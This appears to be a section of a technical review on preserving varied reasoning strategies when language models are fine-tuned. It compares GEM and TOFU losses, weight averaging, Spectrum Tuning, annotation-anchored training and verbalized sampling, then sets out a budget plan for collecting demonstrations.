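A single teacher can produce more varied demonstrations when prompted for them. Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, used six prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, including prompts to explore several solution paths, write a program, reason backwards or recall relevant facts first. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty reasoning. A small router network then assigned each remaining solution to one or both student models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which also learned from each other's internal representations.

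The students averaged 59.2% and 59.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 56.8% and 54.6% for the best earlier method. The evidence for routing itself is weaker. In a test on three of the benchmarks, Mistral did just as well without the router. Gemma's average dropped from 69.6% to 61.2%, but most of the drop came from one benchmark with three possible labels, where it scored 30%, slightly worse than guessing. That score could be the result of a single failed training run.

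Lei and colleagues measured accuracy, so it is unknown whether either student used more strategies. Routing could even reduce the number, because it divides the solutions between the students and each may be trained on fewer kinds. The six prompts are the more useful part of the method for a developer who releases only one model. They require few resources, but they can't add a strategy that the teacher is unable to produce.

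### Changing the loss

The rewards for variety described in the previous section failed to preserve alternative approaches during reinforcement learning. Other researchers have tried to preserve them earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, whose criticisms of the ordinary loss function appear above, proposed replacing it with GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization).

GEM adds a second distribution, q, which controls where the probability comes from. For a demonstration y*, the model π and the controller q have different objectives:

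- π minimises E_q[log π(y)] − log π(y*)
- q maximises E_q[log π(y)] + βH(q)

Here E_q is the average over answers y drawn from q, and H is entropy. The best q is proportional to π^(1/β), so a program can calculate it directly, without a second network. In the toy model with one score per strategy, each step raises the demonstrated strategy's score by one minus its probability under q, and lowers every other strategy's score by that strategy's own probability under q.

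With β = 1, q equals π and this is ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller β puts more of q's weight on strategies that are already likely under the model, so rare strategies lose less probability. With β = 0, only the most likely alternative loses probability, and training stops as soon as the demonstrated strategy is the most likely one. In the toy model, the demonstrated circle is already the most likely strategy under the base model, so training with β = 0 would change nothing.

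Li and colleagues used β = 0.7. With this value, ten steps in the toy model give probabilities of about 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06, compared with 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 under the ordinary loss. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with both losses. On the HumanEval programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with the ordinary loss, while accuracy on a single attempt was about 33% with both. Training required nearly the same resources with either loss.

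Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM has the same gradient as an ordinary loss applied to temperature-scaled probabilities. If the pool uses the strategies with probabilities p, the GEM loss is lowest when the model's probabilities π are proportional to p^β. For the pool in which 80% used the circle, 20% used the discriminant and none used symmetry, β = 0.7 gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling at a temperature of 1/β, or 1.43, would give the same probabilities if training reached its minimum. GEM therefore protects an undemonstrated strategy only because real training stops before that point.

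They also wanted to protect strategies that are present but rare in the demonstrations. Their own loss, called TOFU (Tempered Focal), multiplies GEM's gradient by a weight that depends on p, now the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ = 2, the weight is 1.22 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.03 for one with probability 0.9. A rare strategy therefore has more influence, but so does a rare mistake by a demonstrator.

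To compare the losses on mathematics, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. The table shows the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in repeated attempts, with its average success rate in brackets.

| Loss | MATH500 | MinervaMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% (54.2%) | 30.9% (15.1%) | 81.7% (60.1%) |
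| GEM | 83.2% (59.0%) | 34.9% (15.1%) | 76.2% (61.5%) |
| TOFU | 86.0% (53.8%) | 38.6% (14.7%) | 88.0% (46.8%) |

In all nine comparisons across the three models, TOFU solved more problems at least once than the ordinary loss did, but its average success rate was lower in eight. The 13-point drop on GSM8K is a serious drawback for a user who takes the first answer. GEM solved fewer GSM8K problems than the ordinary loss did with every model, so the benefit on programming problems doesn't carry over reliably.

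On general text, Mistral fine-tuned with TOFU wrote stories almost as varied as the base model's (a Self-BLEU of 12.7 against 11.4, where lower means more varied). Its responses to short instructions (21.2) were much more varied than with the ordinary loss (44.5) but less varied than the base model's (12.7). None of these tests measured how many strategies the model used, and Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open how TOFU would affect later reinforcement learning.

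### Averaging early and late weights

Dang and colleagues tried weight averaging as a remedy. A developer saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and later averages each of its weights with the corresponding weight of the final copy. This method does not change the training loss function.

In the toy model, averaging the scores after one step with those after ten gives 0.85 for the circle, 0.08 for the discriminant and 0.07 for symmetry. The two alternatives are more than twice as likely as in the final copy. This result isn't guaranteed in a real network, because averaging weights differs from averaging scores, but it agrees with the benefit Dang and colleagues reported.

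The method requires only storage for the early copy and a few tests to choose the proportions, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. The method helps little if the first pass over the data has already removed a strategy, which can happen with a large dataset.

### Training on sets of valid outputs

Fine-tuning data can also show a model directly that a prompt can have many acceptable responses. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as survey answers by different people, poems in a given form and random draws from a distribution.

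Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by many outputs in random order. The loss covers only the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones. A fifth of the examples have no description, and in those the first output doesn't count towards the loss. Training starts from a base model and makes one pass over the data.

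In a test on 22 new tasks, the researchers gave each model only a task description, drew 100 outputs and counted the different valid ones. Gemma-3-12B averaged 40.5 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the better of its base and standard instruction-tuned versions. The corresponding averages were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen3-14B, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the advantage over the base models disappeared when the prompt also contained three examples. The average over the three families was then 49.2 for Spectrum Tuning, 44.2 for the base models and 20.7 for the instruction-tuned ones.

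Much of the improvement seems to come from the training data. With the same format and number of training sequences, models trained on tasks with many valid outputs averaged 21.8 different valid outputs, compared with 12.7 for models trained on tests of knowledge and ability.

But Sorensen and colleagues counted two outputs as different unless they matched exactly, which is a poor test for solution strategies because a reworded circle argument would count as new. Their Spectrum-Tuned models also did worse than instruction-tuned models on general abilities and often ignored precise requirements such as a word limit. Spectrum Tuning may be better suited to a model that generates ideas or training data than to one that has to answer most questions correctly on the first attempt.

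### Choosing an answer separately from writing it

With annotation-anchored training, Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write from the writing itself. The method changes all three stages of a model's life:

1. Before pretraining, another language model reads each chunk of text and adds tags that describe its content, such as the topic, people and location. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text, so it learns a wide range of tags.
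2. In fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, tags for the response, and the response. The loss covers only the response. The model learns to write a response that fits the tags, but the demonstrations don't directly train it to choose those tags.
3. In use, the model first generates its own tags and then a response to match. The user sees only the response.

The reported sixfold reduction in collapse comes from the story test described earlier. For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the stories' labels was 8.30 with the new method, 0.26 below the ordinary base model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 1.68. The smaller models benefited less. With the new method, the drop was 3.7 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 2.3 times smaller for the 1-billion-parameter model.

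The method also made the model much less sensitive to narrow demonstrations. In the experiment with restricted story sets, the variety of personas in the output hardly depended on how many personas were in the data. Accuracy on standard tests was about the same with either method (36.4% versus 35.4% on GSM8K for the largest model).

The main drawback is that the tags have to be included from pretraining onward. Adding them only in fine-tuning gave the 1-billion-parameter model an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who downloads a finished base model therefore gets much less of the benefit. Leaving out the tags when generating stories also removed most of the benefit.

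Springer and colleagues suggest that tags could name a proof strategy, but leave this to future work. A tag such as "method: symmetry" would keep the model choosing symmetry as often as it did after pretraining. But it would not teach the model to write a good symmetry argument if all the demonstrations use the circle, so tagging may still need some demonstrations of each strategy.

### Asking for several answers at once

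Users who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several responses and a probability for each. In their example, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all tell the same joke when asked for one about coffee. Asking for five jokes with probabilities makes it much harder for a model to give only that joke. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities, or try them all.

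For a mathematics problem, the prompt could ask for three different methods and how likely the model would be to use each. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered the probability of a symmetry argument to 0.03. Sixteen ordinary samples then include a symmetry argument less than 40% of the time. If the model lists symmetry among its three methods, the user can request five attempts that use it. The stated probabilities are generated text and may not match how often the model uses each method, so dividing attempts evenly among the methods is safer when a program can check the answers.

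Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can recover only strategies the model can still produce. If the model completes a symmetry argument in one of twenty attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 0.23. If fine-tuning has destroyed that ability, more attempts won't help. In the experiments described earlier, naming an algorithmic paradigm or asking for several stories at once helped only partly. Asking for a list of methods also takes more computing, and some of the methods may not work. Prompting is still a good first test of whether a strategy is rare rather than lost, before anyone pays for new demonstrations.

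### A plan for $100,000

Suppose a developer has $100,000 for demonstrations of competition mathematics, and each solution takes two hours at $100 an hour. The developer would usually buy one solution to each of 500 problems. The same money could instead pay for the following.

| Use | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial problems for 20 candidates | 40 solutions | $8,000 |
| 110 problems with several methods | 330 solutions | $66,000 |
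| 70 problems with one natural method | 70 solutions | $14,000 |
| Human checks of which method each answer uses | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Reserve for missing methods | 40 solutions | $8,000 |

This plan covers 180 problems instead of 500, not counting the trial and the reserve. The experiments by Ju and Du and their colleagues suggest that the narrower coverage does little harm with a few hundred examples or fewer, but nobody knows whether that holds for much larger datasets. If nearly every problem in a subject has one natural method, the usual plan is better.

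Five candidates should come from each of four unrelated networks, to lower the chance of missing a strategy. All of them solve the same two trial problems, so the developer can see who works differently as well as who is accurate.

Lee and colleagues' filter can identify problems that are solvable by several methods. At the rates they reported for their two harder benchmarks, finding 110 suitable problems would require screening roughly 230 to 330 candidates.

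Three people then solve each of these problems, but letting them choose the method would waste much of the money. If 20% of people prefer the discriminant and the rest prefer the circle, three independent solutions will include both methods for only about 53 of the 110 problems (48%). The developer should therefore assign each person a different method and drop any solution that is wrong or forced. Assigning methods serves the same purpose as asking a robot's demonstrator to act several times from the same position. Everyone can still follow the same layout rules.

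During fine-tuning, the developer saves an early copy of the model in case averaging is needed. Afterwards, the developer tests the base model, the early copy and the final copy on new problems with several known methods. Each model produces 64 answers per problem, and one judge groups the correct ones by method to estimate coverage at 16. At ten minutes per pair, the 40 hours of human work are enough to check 240 pairs of answers against the judge's groups. The comparison should also include accuracy on one attempt, since a gain in coverage may not be worth a large loss in accuracy.

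If a method has disappeared from the final copy of the model, the developer can name it in the prompt. If the model then solves the problem with that method, averaging the weights or changing the prompt may be enough to restore it. If the model keeps failing, the developer uses the reserve to pay for 40 demonstrations of the missing method on problems where it works well.
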